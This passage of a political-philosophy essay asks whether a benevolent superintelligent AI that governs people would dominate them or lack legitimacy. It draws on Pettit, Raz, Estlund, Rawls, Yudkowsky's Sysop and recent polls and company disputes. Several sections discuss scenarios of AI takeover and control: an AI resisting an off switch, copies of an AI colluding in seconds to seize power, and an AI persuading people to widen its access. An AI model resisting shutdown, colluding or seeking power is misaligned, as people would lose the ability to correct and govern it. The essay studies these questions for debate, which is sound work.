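Luck (2024) replied to Sparrow in the same journal, *AI & Society*. *Freedom, AI and God* reduces Sparrow's argument to three premises: we should want to be free; if we should want to be free, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us; and if we shouldn't want anything to dominate us, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could stop him. By the same reasoning, we should hope God does not exist, however good he would be. Anyone who hopes a good God exists must either find a relevant difference between God and the AI or reject one of the premises.

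Luck considers four possible differences between God and the AI, based on Sparrow's own remarks, and thinks they all fail. God is good, but the AI is well-meaning too, and Sparrow thinks that isn't enough to make us free. God might consult us before acting, but we couldn't overthrow him if we disliked the outcome. Sparrow doubts that a machine built so that it can't want certain things would be a genuine agent, but God can't want to do evil, and few people take that as a reason to doubt that he is an agent. You presumably can't make yourself want to torture a child, and you are still an agent. Finally, we couldn't look the AI in the eye as an equal, but we can't do that with God either.

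A more promising difference is that God, on Luck's definition, is necessarily good, whereas an AI is good only if its engineers succeeded. That is a strong reason to fear a real AI more than a perfect God. But it doesn't help Sparrow's argument, which is supposed to work even if there is no chance that the AI is bad.

The comparison won't persuade everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Someone who shares his view can accept Luck's parallel and still keep all of Sparrow's premises.

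Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free without qualification. He imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If the AI can't act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as we can have while a good agent can still intervene when that is right.

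The example is persuasive mostly because the AI protects the aliens from attack. Even a minimal state may stop people from attacking others, so a libertarian could welcome this intervention and still object to an AI that interfered with Sam for his own good. But an AI strong enough to stop a war fleet is also strong enough to control Sam's diet. Luck's case supports accepting an AI that strong if nothing weaker would protect the aliens.

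Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have power over their children that the children can't control, and probably should have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer to this kind of comparison, which is that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if one part of it is bad. Children's rights made family life better by limiting what parents could do, and if parents must keep some unchecked power, that is because removing it would destroy other things children need. The same may be true of the AI, though parents lose most of their power when their children grow up. Luck shows that losing freedom could be worth it. He also concludes that if a friendly AI were bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason, but that doesn't follow. The loss could be worth accepting and still be bad, and it would be better to get the same benefits from an AI with less power.

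### Replies to other premises

Carter and Kramer would reject Sparrow's first premise, because they think unused power makes people unfree only if it restricts what they can do. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) raises a related problem for Pettit, which arises when a person regards domination as consistent with her own best interests, as the widow may regard the AI's power. A republican could reply that a contented slave might see his master's power the same way and still be unfree.

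Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees with Sparrow that a superintelligent ruler would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, but his analysis raises doubts about the third premise. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans can recommend replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate. Those reforms don't address the problem if a ruler's power comes from being far cleverer than everyone else. Rost points out that Pettit developed his theory for rulers and subjects with roughly similar minds. He thinks nobody has yet explained what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of a ruler that far outperforms them.

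People can contest decisions they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still complain that the surgeon operated on the wrong knee. Rost accepts that people can judge an authority by its results when it is moderately more capable than they are. But he argues that a far more capable AI could shape the measures people use to judge it, and that its interventions would make it hard to tell what would have happened without them. So people could contest an eviction, but perhaps not a twenty-year economic plan.

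Someone who rejects non-domination as an account of freedom can still object to having a master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares Pettit's view with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects to having another individual as one's master but doesn't tie this closely to freedom. An AI with no wants of its own may not be a master in Kolodny's sense, just as a river that can drown a village isn't the villagers' superior. But unlike a river, an AI that governs for people's good must act on some view of what is good for them.

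### An AI that cannot act against people

Since the complaint is about the AI's power, the natural remedy is to reduce it. Engineers and governments might build limits into the AI, let people switch it off, or divide it among many owners. Moen explains that Pettit's standard requires interference to be outside the powerful party's reach, not just very improbable. Critics object that somebody can always interfere with somebody, so by this standard nobody has ever been free. Pettit and Skinner answer that institutions only have to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity.

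A built-in limit might be physical. An AI that answers medical questions and controls no robots, locks or bank accounts can't evict the widow, whatever its goals. That removes the power, at least until somebody connects the AI to the locks or the AI persuades somebody to do so.

The limit might instead be on the AI's motives. Sparrow says that an AI that could want to harm us, but never does, would still dominate us. He suggests that an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to harm us could preserve our freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that an AI with fixed motives might have a fixed and mistaken idea of our interests.

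Even if engineers could make the limit work, its wording would matter. An AI that can't act against Sam's interests could still take away his pastries, because doing so might be good for him. To protect his freedom, the limit would have to stop the AI from interfering with him even for his own good, with exceptions for things like stopping a murder.

Republicans also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On one of the two main views, power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, so a permanent, published limit in the AI's design could be enough. On the other view, the people affected must control the power themselves. A limit chosen by the company that built the AI wouldn't meet that requirement, and if the company could change the limit, residents would have to worry about the company instead.

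### An AI that people can switch off

An off switch gives people some control, but only if it works when the AI would prefer that it didn't. Rost sees three ways to get a superintelligent AI to accept shutdown. It could value accepting correction, its design could make resistance impossible, or it could be too weak to resist. He says the first restates the alignment problem, nobody has demonstrated the second at that level of ability, and the third contradicts the assumption that the AI is so capable. (He leaves open that an AI might reason its way to accepting correction.)

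If the switch works only because the AI allows it to, then the AI still has all its power and is merely unlikely to use it. The kind master could likewise give his slaves a bell and promise to free them whenever they rang it. They would be much better off, but they would still depend on him to keep his promise. Rost mentions the Roman general Cincinnatus, who was made dictator in 458 BC, ended the danger in sixteen days and resigned at once. Other Romans could put pressure on a dictator who tried to stay, but people might have no way to put pressure on a superintelligent AI.

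An off switch also works only if people can survive without the AI. If everyone would starve within a month of switching it off, residents would put up with almost anything before doing so. Keeping some farmers and doctors in practice would make the switch more useful.

If five officials hold the switch, they may be able to make the AI do what they want by threatening to turn it off. If shutting it down takes a majority of the town's 1,000 residents, an AI that treats 600 of them well can treat the other 400 as it likes. Thomas Simpson argues more generally, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. If he is right, a switch can transfer domination from the AI to the majority but can't end it.

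Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject that conclusion. They argue that no group could organise itself to take over the legal system as long as citizens stay vigilant and resist decisions that don't serve their common interests. This is plausible in a healthy democracy, but it assumes that citizens will keep those habits, and critics reply that habits change. It also assumes that takeovers are hard to organise, and machines that are very good at organising would make them easier.

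### An AI divided among many owners

Dividing the AI among several owners would help the widow. If five owners each had an AI that offered food and housing, and one evicted her, she could go to another. No owner would have much power over her, because she wouldn't need any particular one. Rost likewise thinks that several AIs with different objectives could check each other, and that any workable proposal would probably need something like this.

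The owners could still combine. If any three of the five can overpower the other two, any of ten trios could take over. With nine owners, there are 126 possible groups of five. A larger group is harder to assemble and keep secret, so dividing power more widely may make a takeover much less likely even though more groups could attempt it. But the power to dominate people still exists, and it belongs to whichever group forms first. Human conspirators have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other not to talk. AIs might do all this in seconds, especially if they were copies of the same model, and dividing power among them would then do little to prevent a takeover.

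Dividing the AI among owners also creates human masters, some of whom may be less kind than the machine. Of the three remedies, only physical limits clearly remove power without handing it to someone else, and they make the AI less capable. The other two can still be well worth having. A strict republican will say they fall short, but someone who mainly wants to avoid eviction will care a great deal about how likely it is.

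### Where libertarians divide

Libertarians who think only actual coercion makes people unfree have no complaint about power that the AI never uses. Hayek wrote that in a mining town with one employer, a manager who disliked a worker might exercise an "arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over him. In a criticism of Hayek on the Mises Institute's website, Murray Rothbard replied that dismissing a worker is just refusing to trade with him any further, and that no reason for doing so is objectively more arbitrary than another. By this reasoning, the AI wouldn't coerce the widow even if it evicted her from a flat it owned and had never promised her. Having the power to use force isn't coercion either, as long as the AI doesn't threaten to use it.

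Hayek is harder to place because he described freedom in two ways. Hamowy, in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, quotes Hayek's definition of coercion, on which one man's actions "are made to serve another man's will" for the other's purpose. By this definition, an AI that has never made the widow do anything hasn't coerced her. It has coerced Sam if it forces him to diet, unless his health counts as his own purpose even when he would rather have a pastry. But Hayek also described freedom as independence of the arbitrary will of another, which sounds much more like Pettit.

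Many libertarians distrust concentrated power however they define freedom. They usually point to the risk that a good ruler will die, change or turn out not to have been good. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to abuse its power, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. This is a powerful argument against handing control to any AI that people could build soon, but it becomes weaker as the risk falls and does not apply to a flawless AI.

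A libertarian who would still want an off switch for a flawless AI must object to something besides the risk, and that seems to be domination itself. She would then need to explain why she objects to the AI's unused power over the widow but not to the power an employer or a landlord has over someone who can't afford to leave.

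## Whether governing well gives a right to govern

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. It matters once the AI gives orders, such as requiring residents to have check-ups and fining those who don't, because residents then need to know whether they have to obey. If the AI is legitimate, a resident who dodges the fine does wrong even if nobody notices. If it isn't, the AI is taking her money by force, however good its medical judgement is.

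### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave probably the best argument that ruling well can confer a right to rule. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he says that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by following their own judgement. He calls this the service conception, because the authority helps people do what they had reason to do anyway. For example, Sam has a reason not to poison his neighbours, but he may not know which weedkillers get into the well, so a ban on the dangerous ones helps him avoid poisoning them.

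Sam has to treat the ban as more than advice. Suppose he must choose between two weedkillers, and the AI picks the safe one 95 per cent of the time while Sam picks it 80 per cent. If he follows the AI only when he agrees with it, he always acts on his own judgement and is right 80 per cent of the time. To do better, he has to obey when he thinks the AI is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in about 83 per cent of the cases where they disagree.

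On Raz's account, an authority can have more power over some people than others. Sam has a duty to defer to the government about weedkillers, but a toxicologist who knows more about them than the government does may not. Raz therefore thinks that governments have less authority than they claim. The AI would know more than the toxicologist too, so on this argument it would have a stronger claim to obedience than any government in history. Nobody would have to elect it. As Rost points out, people wouldn't have to understand its reasoning either, as long as they could assess its record independently. That is easy enough with weedkillers, because anyone can have the well tested.

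### Matters people should decide for themselves

Raz adds that an authority is justified only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself, a limit often called the independence condition. Suppose the AI could predict far better than Dot whom she would be happy with. She might be wise to ask its advice, but an order to marry the man at the top of its list would take away a choice she has good reason to want to make herself, even if the man were perfect.

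People disagree about where this limit lies. Hardly anyone minds being kept from making their own mistakes with weedkiller. Sam's pastries are a harder case, because it seems partly up to him how much pleasure to give up for a longer life. His insulin dose is different, because he presumably just wants it to be correct.

Some public decisions are like choosing a weedkiller, where getting the right answer matters most, but others are more like choosing whom to marry, where it matters more that people decide for themselves. A town might care about deciding for itself what its schools teach about its past, or how many newcomers to accept. If so, Raz's limit on authority rules out much AI rule.

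But a resident of a town of 1,000 doesn't decide the town's affairs alone, and her vote almost never changes the result. A supporter of AI rule can fairly say that she loses much less control over her life when the AI sets the town's budget than when it picks her husband. But she does lose the chance to argue, stand for office and perhaps win next time, which matters a lot to some people and hardly at all to others.

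### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that expertise doesn't give anyone a right to rule, even where getting the right answer is what matters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people are better at finding them. He imagines telling such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A good financial adviser might manage your savings better than you do, and you might be foolish to ignore her advice, but she has no right to fine you for ignoring it.

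Someone who agrees with Raz could answer that the adviser lacks authority because your savings are your own business, whereas weedkiller gets into everyone's water, so someone has to make a rule. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the AI's claim to rule depend partly on the need for a common rule, and other bodies could supply one. If ability were enough, authority would also pass to a slightly better AI as soon as someone switched it on, even if nobody in the town had heard of it.

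Another objection to rule by experts, from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is much weaker against the hypothetical AI. Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group has ever shown. Rost notes that a superintelligent AI might seem to meet the requirement for knowledge, and an aligned one would presumably have the virtue as well. Estlund's objection still applies because it doesn't depend on the experts governing badly.

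Estlund thinks authority can exist without actual agreement. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders passengers to help the injured. One passenger, Joe, refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong of him to withhold his consent.

This argument helps supporters of AI rule. If an epidemic were killing thousands and people had to follow the AI's orders to stop it, refusing to accept its authority might be wrong too. But the flight attendant can't tell Joe what to eat once the ambulances have taken the injured away. An AI that can treat ordinary illness by opening a free clinic doesn't need anyone to obey it, so the argument gives it little authority outside emergencies.

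### Whether anyone has agreed

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are by nature free and equal, and that no one can come under another's political power without consenting. Since few people expressly agree to be governed, he added that they consent tacitly by owning land in a country, or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume thought this was absurd. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

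A. John Simmons, a philosopher who defends much of Locke's theory, imagines a chairman who announces a plan and asks anyone who objects to say so by cutting off an arm. Staying silent wouldn't show that anyone agreed. Simmons concludes that existing states have no legitimate authority over most of their citizens. He doesn't infer that people should abolish them, because a state can be worth having without having a right to command any particular person. Similarly, a restaurant can be very good for a town without having a right to bill people who never ate there.

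Michael Huemer, who objected to a tax-funded basic income, argues in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that no state has authority. He still thinks people may sometimes use force. In his example, if a lifeboat is sinking and the passengers won't bail, someone may force them to at gunpoint, but may not then order a passenger to stop eating crisps because crisps are unhealthy.

This partly helps the AI's supporters. If Congress has no right to command people who never agreed to obey it, an AI that replaced Congress wouldn't be overthrowing a legitimate ruler, and it might govern better. But the AI wouldn't be legitimate either. It would have to justify each use of force, and that might be harder for it than for Congress, because a machine that can provide medicine almost for free has less need to force anyone to pay.

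The AI could also ask everyone for consent, which no large state has managed to do. It could spend an hour explaining its terms to each of the 1,000 residents and accept whatever answer they gave. Locke and Simmons should approve of such a ruler, as long as it left alone anyone who refused.

Some philosophers take a middle way and treat the state as a trustee, which must act for the people whose affairs it manages even if they didn't choose it. Rost thinks this theory is the most favorable to AI government. It still requires that people be able to revoke the arrangement, which might be impossible if the trustee is much cleverer than they are. Trusteeship also seems better suited to children and people who are very ill than to Sam, who can manage his own affairs and wants to.

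### Reasons that citizens can't follow

Suppose the AI moves the town's market from Saturday to Wednesday because it has calculated that this will prevent two deaths over ten years, through thousands of tiny effects on traffic, sleep and the spread of colds. No resident could check the calculation in a lifetime. It would be misleading to say that the change is about traffic, so the AI says that it can't fully explain the decision.

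John Rawls would have worried about rule by an AI even if its decisions were right. He held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that rulers must justify their power with public reason, meaning considerations that all citizens can understand and assess. Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler whose reasoning is opaque fails this test. He thinks it also fails Jürgen Habermas's test, which requires laws to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. The AI isn't one of those citizens, so it would fail Habermas's test even if it explained its reasoning perfectly clearly.

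People already live under decisions they can't follow. Few voters could check a central bank's economic models, for example, but rival economists can, and they object publicly when they find a mistake. Rost says that delegating power to such bodies works because legislatures and voters can monitor them and take the power back, whereas a far more capable AI would understand the public much better than the public understood it.

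A better reply is that Rawls's test applies mainly to the constitution. Citizens might agree, for reasons they understand, to a constitution that lets an AI set market days. This is plausible where they can check the results. It is less plausible where the hard part is deciding what result to want, but the AI could often calculate the consequences and leave that decision to residents. They can't follow the calculation, but they can understand a choice between keeping their Saturday market and saving about two lives in ten years. If they make that choice themselves, they are still governing with the AI's advice.

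Fairness raises a similar problem. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. If the AI puts the next three clinics on the north side of town, it may have given everybody's interests equal weight, but people on the south side can't tell whether it has.

Rost assesses AI authority on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, correctability, non-domination, limited scope and resilience under stress. He finds that a superintelligent ruler has structural failures on four of them. He thinks better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but that incomprehensible reasoning and permanent domination require new political theory. He also finds that checks that normally work separately start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler. For example, four independent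 checks that each catch 70 per cent of abuses together miss less than 1 per cent, but if all four rely on the same inspectors, who miss 30 per cent, the four together still miss 30 per cent.

Rost's standard is strict. He would reject a proposal that fails on any one of the six dimensions, though he admits that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. His argument also concerns an AI far beyond human ability. An AI about as clever as the best human experts could usually explain its reasoning to them, and they could explain that reasoning to everyone else.

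It may also be unclear who is ruling. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for computer systems used to exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that a system very likely holds power itself if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. If a company controls the system, the company has the power. By this test, people who voted for Alexander's Claude 10 might be electing Anthropic, unless nobody at the company could change what it did in office.

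Lazar also describes a kind of rule that people cannot break. In its virtual world Horizons, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's figure so that users can't grope each other, which seems a clear improvement. But an AI that ran a town this way could make it impossible to hold the market on Saturday, and a resident who thought that rule illegitimate could not break it in protest.

### The dispute among people at AI companies

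In late 2026 people who work at AI companies began to argue about this in public. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but says the views are his own, adapted his essay "The Silent Consensus" from a Harvard lecture for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. It describes a mostly unspoken belief that humans will inevitably give up their leading role in world affairs, or at least that a robust alternative is hard to imagine. Some who hold this belief welcome it and others are resigned to it, but Ball says he despises it.

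He thinks the claim that AI is only a tool without real understanding is mostly denial, and he doesn't rely on it. One of his arguments is that humans built civilisation and are its stewards. This gives people a reason to care who runs it, but building it doesn't obviously make them its best or only rightful rulers. He is more convincing when he says that having a neighbour with better judgement doesn't take away his standing as a citizen, and that he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change this. That is close to Estlund's argument, and it applies however good the machine's judgement is.

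On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, mentions an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, responded the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for that advantage, and that this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

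Some of the usual objections to autocracy, such as that autocrats are often cruel or corrupt and tend to leave power to unsuitable sons, don't apply to a flawless AI. But Amodei's argument was about self-determination, which people would lose even under a good ruler, so the comparison with autocracy still supports it. He distinguishes governing from particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable and will save many lives.

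Williams doesn't believe Amodei. In a post on 5 December, Williams says that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei, finding Amodei's statement consistent with his public record. The closest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz found was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts that Anthropic fully approved.

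The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports two earlier remarks that are more awkward for Amodei. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around, and in February 2026 he said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should be turned over to AI. Neither remark amounts to support for AI rule. The first was a forecast, and a hospital can let an AI run a ventilator without letting it make laws. Still, some readers' suspicion isn't surprising.

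Other executives have said similar things. According to The Straits Times, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering to cure cancer in return for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Wang also finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field, as Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will' to AI*. Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

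All of them have a commercial interest in what the public believes. Anthropic had been a public company for about a week when Amodei wrote, so he had a good reason to disown an unpopular idea. OpenAI and Meta benefit if people associate that idea with Anthropic. The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic told investors that each Claude model speeds up work on the next one, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon says that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that organisations end up bringing powerful AI about faster and giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do. The argument about self-determination is just as good whether or not the people making it are sincere.

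### What the public says

If legitimacy depends on consent, what people want matters. Most available surveys are American, and the answers vary a good deal with the question asked.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60 per cent opposed any role in decisions about how to govern the country. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 per cent of the same sample wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims. So people who don't want AI to govern may still be happy for it to check up on welfare recipients, which went badly in the Netherlands.

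A poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, completed on 2 November 2025, found much more support for AI rule. Rasmussen Reports (2025) first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. Forty-one per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. The Heartland Institute (2025), which commissioned the poll with Rasmussen, called the result shocking. Reminding people that they dislike politicians probably raised support, and the sample excluded everyone over 39. Even so, two in five respondents supported a transfer of power that the question described quite bluntly.

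Trust in AI's moral judgement is low. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions". 23 per cent said a great deal or a fair amount, while 64 per cent said not much or not at all. In an AP-NORC poll that October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

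Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers smaller decisions. Fewer than one in ten people would let an AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as parole, loans or priority for a medical procedure, although 72 per cent had used a major AI tool.

A poll by Blue Rose Research comes closest to the hypothetical because it asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that, of just over 2,000 American adults, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that people are rejecting the futures in which AI goes well as well as those in which it goes wrong.

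That may be too strong. Someone who rejects a world run by AI may doubt that the AI would be kind, even when the question tells her to assume it. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) also accuses an earlier survey by the same pollster, Blue Rose, of leading with the 69 per cent who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and burying the finding that Americans were almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI's future. Still, Pew's survey also found majorities against AI rule, using different wording and asking about the present as much as the future. An AI that took power in America today would do so against the wishes of most people there.

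### A vote for AI rule

People could change their minds, especially after a few years of free clinics. Suppose the town holds a referendum on AI rule. Voters have seen how the AI performs, opponents get a proper hearing, and the AI stays out of the campaign because it is far more persuasive than anyone else. AI rule wins with 60 per cent of the vote.

For Raz, the vote makes little difference, because the AI's authority depends on how well it serves people. Locke thought that people who join a political society agree to accept the majority's decisions, so he might say the result binds everyone who joined. Simmons would ask whether the other 40 per cent ever joined. If they didn't, the AI has no more right to command them than the old council had.

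People who think that elections confer authority should probably accept an AI that voters elect, at least for a while, since they already accept that voters may elect a foolish mayor. This is uncomfortable for Amodei, who wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI and thinks that government by AI is a terrible idea, because such a process might choose it. He could answer that the right to self-determination doesn't include the power to give that right up. Mill similarly thought that nobody should enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to abandon it.

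That answer is much stronger if the vote is permanent. Locke held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, and a town's children are in the same position. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should expire by then.

In the town, the people who voted for AI rule would cease to be a majority even sooner. Suppose that 2 per cent of voters die or leave each year, regardless of how they voted, and new voters replace them. After ten years, those who voted for AI rule make up about 49 per cent of the electorate. After 35 years, they make up about 30 per cent, and more than half of the voters had no say in the decision.

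Voters already bind their successors to some extent. Constitutions are hard to amend, and Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But that rule protects later voters' power to make decisions, whereas a vote for permanent AI rule would end it. A supporter might reply that every generation does things its successors can't undo, such as draining a marsh or driving a species to extinction. Those acts, some of them wrong, still left later generations free to decide what to do next.

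If the AI were as good as its supporters believed, later voters could keep choosing it, so it isn't clear what a vote to make its rule permanent would add. Permanence would matter only if most later voters wanted to remove the AI. A demagogue might have tricked them into dismissing an excellent ruler, and Alexander's worries about AI-made propaganda make that a reasonable fear. But the voters who made the AI's rule permanent could also have been mistaken, and they had never lived under it.

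## AI government that is limited or optional

Voters who worry about making a permanent mistake could give an AI a much smaller role, or let each person choose whether to live under it. Proposals differ in who enforces the rules, what the rules forbid and how people can leave.

### An AI that only prevents force

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Sysop Scenario" in which an AI acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The name comes from the system operators who run computer networks. People could do as they liked with whatever they owned. But if someone tried to turn some of it into a laser and aim it at someone else's house, the attempt would fail and they would get something like an error message. The rest of the time, they might not notice the Sysop.

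Yudkowsky compared the Sysop with a future in which many communities each have their own AI. He expected that future to break down because one of the AIs would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would reach 50 per cent after 69 AIs and 95 per cent after about 300. Perfect defences would keep the aggressor out, but they would also protect what he called a "hell polis", a community whose rulers torture people and cannot be stopped by outsiders.

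He also imagined that the AI would begin by offering everyone alive a six-billionth of the Solar System, or the option of staying on Earth. People who lived as software could copy themselves very fast, so anyone who created a new citizen might have to give that citizen enough computing power to live on. These rules seem reasonable, and left-libertarians might like the equal shares, but they go far beyond preventing violence. An AI can't forbid theft until property rights are settled, and this one would settle them by deciding who owns nearly everything.

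Nobody votes for the Sysop either. Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI would take on the role only if it predicted a good outcome, and that its programmers shouldn't decide for it.

### Whether anything else is stable

In August 2001, members of the Extropian mailing list, an early forum for radical technology enthusiasts, argued about whether there was any alternative to the Sysop. Brian Atkins (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, defended the Sysop on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's book. He had asked what the stable state could be "if not Sysop or total death". He thought a single hostile AI could kill everyone, and that the danger would increase as people became more powerful.

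Anders Sandberg (2001), writing under the same title, answered that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society that keeps growing and changing, where disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He admitted such a society was messy and hard to analyse.

Sandberg also doubted that a Sysop could do its job. Some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can settle whether they are dangerous. (Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.) A Sysop would have to either ban everything it couldn't check, which would stop most progress, or let some dangers through. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything it met. But a simulation shows only what a program does while the simulation lasts, and the program could become dangerous later.

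The Sysop could avoid this problem by waiting until the program attacked someone, as the police mostly do, provided it could react in time.

Sandberg also objected that, to watch a whole society, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the society did and grow whenever the society became more complex. Atkins thought the Sysop need only be as clever as the cleverest being it watched, and that it could station copies of itself in different places and remember how to handle anything it had already examined. That would help with single objects, but many weapons are made by combining things that are harmless separately. A Sysop that had inspected 1,000 substances one at a time would still have 499,500 pairs to check.

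Atkins and Sandberg discussed different versions of what the Sysop would forbid. Atkins compared it to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. In his version, people could own any technology and would be stopped only from using it against others. Sandberg replied to a stricter version, in which safety required keeping dangerous inventions from nearly everyone.

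Atkins's claim that we must choose between a Sysop and death depends on how fast weapons work compared with defences. A messy society can survive many attacks with viruses that take three months to spread if it can make and deliver a vaccine in two weeks, but it can't survive a weapon that kills everyone in a day. Yudkowsky wrote that either attack or defence could win. That seems right, and it means "Sysop or total death" is much too confident.

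### Whether perfect enforcement is evil

The following June, Eugen Leitl argued on the same list that the Sysop's absolute enforcement was "intrinsically evil", whatever the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between blocking a gunman's shot and threatening him with life in prison, except that blocking it works better and frightens nobody. But he agreed with Leitl that it would be evil for the AI to adjust people's minds so that they never thought of shooting.

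Leitl also feared that a single enforcer would remove a lot of choice from the world. Yudkowsky answered that society and physics already leave him with fewer choices than he would have under a friendly Sysop. He may be right about the number of choices, but physics is a poor comparison because a Sysop has to judge between people. It has to decide who is the burglar and who owns the house, whereas gravity pulls equally on both.

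Imperfect enforcement also gives people some protection against bad laws. Yudkowsky gave slavery as an example of something a Sysop could make physically impossible. But if the American government had built a Sysop in 1850 to protect property as the law then defined it, no slave could have escaped and nobody could have hidden one. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of worry was that the AI should learn how people revise their moral views, instead of copying its programmers' conclusions. That would solve the problem if it worked, but if it failed, people could no longer show what was wrong with the rules by breaking them.

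By then Yudkowsky said he had already stopped talking about the Sysop. He complained that it kept distracting people from the separate problem of making an AI friendly.

### How Nozick arrives at a minimal state

A Sysop would enforce roughly what Nozick's minimal state enforces, but it would come to power differently. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government, and who hire private agencies for protection. When two agencies disagree about a case, they may fight until one wins, retreat to separate areas, or agree on a judge whose rulings both accept. Each outcome tends to leave one dominant agency or federation in an area, although nobody set out to create a state.

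Some people still prefer to protect themselves. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may stop them from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because its clients shouldn't have to risk an unfair punishment. But this ban puts the people it restrains at a disadvantage, so the agency has to compensate them, most simply by protecting them too. Once it protects everyone in the area, it is a minimal state, and Nozick thinks it has become one without violating anyone's rights.

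Few states, if any, began this way. Murray Rothbard made this objection in 1977 and added that a story about how a state could arise peacefully does not excuse one that arose violently. An AI government might come closer to the peaceful story than any existing government has, if people hired AI guards one household at a time and one company's guards turned out to be the best.

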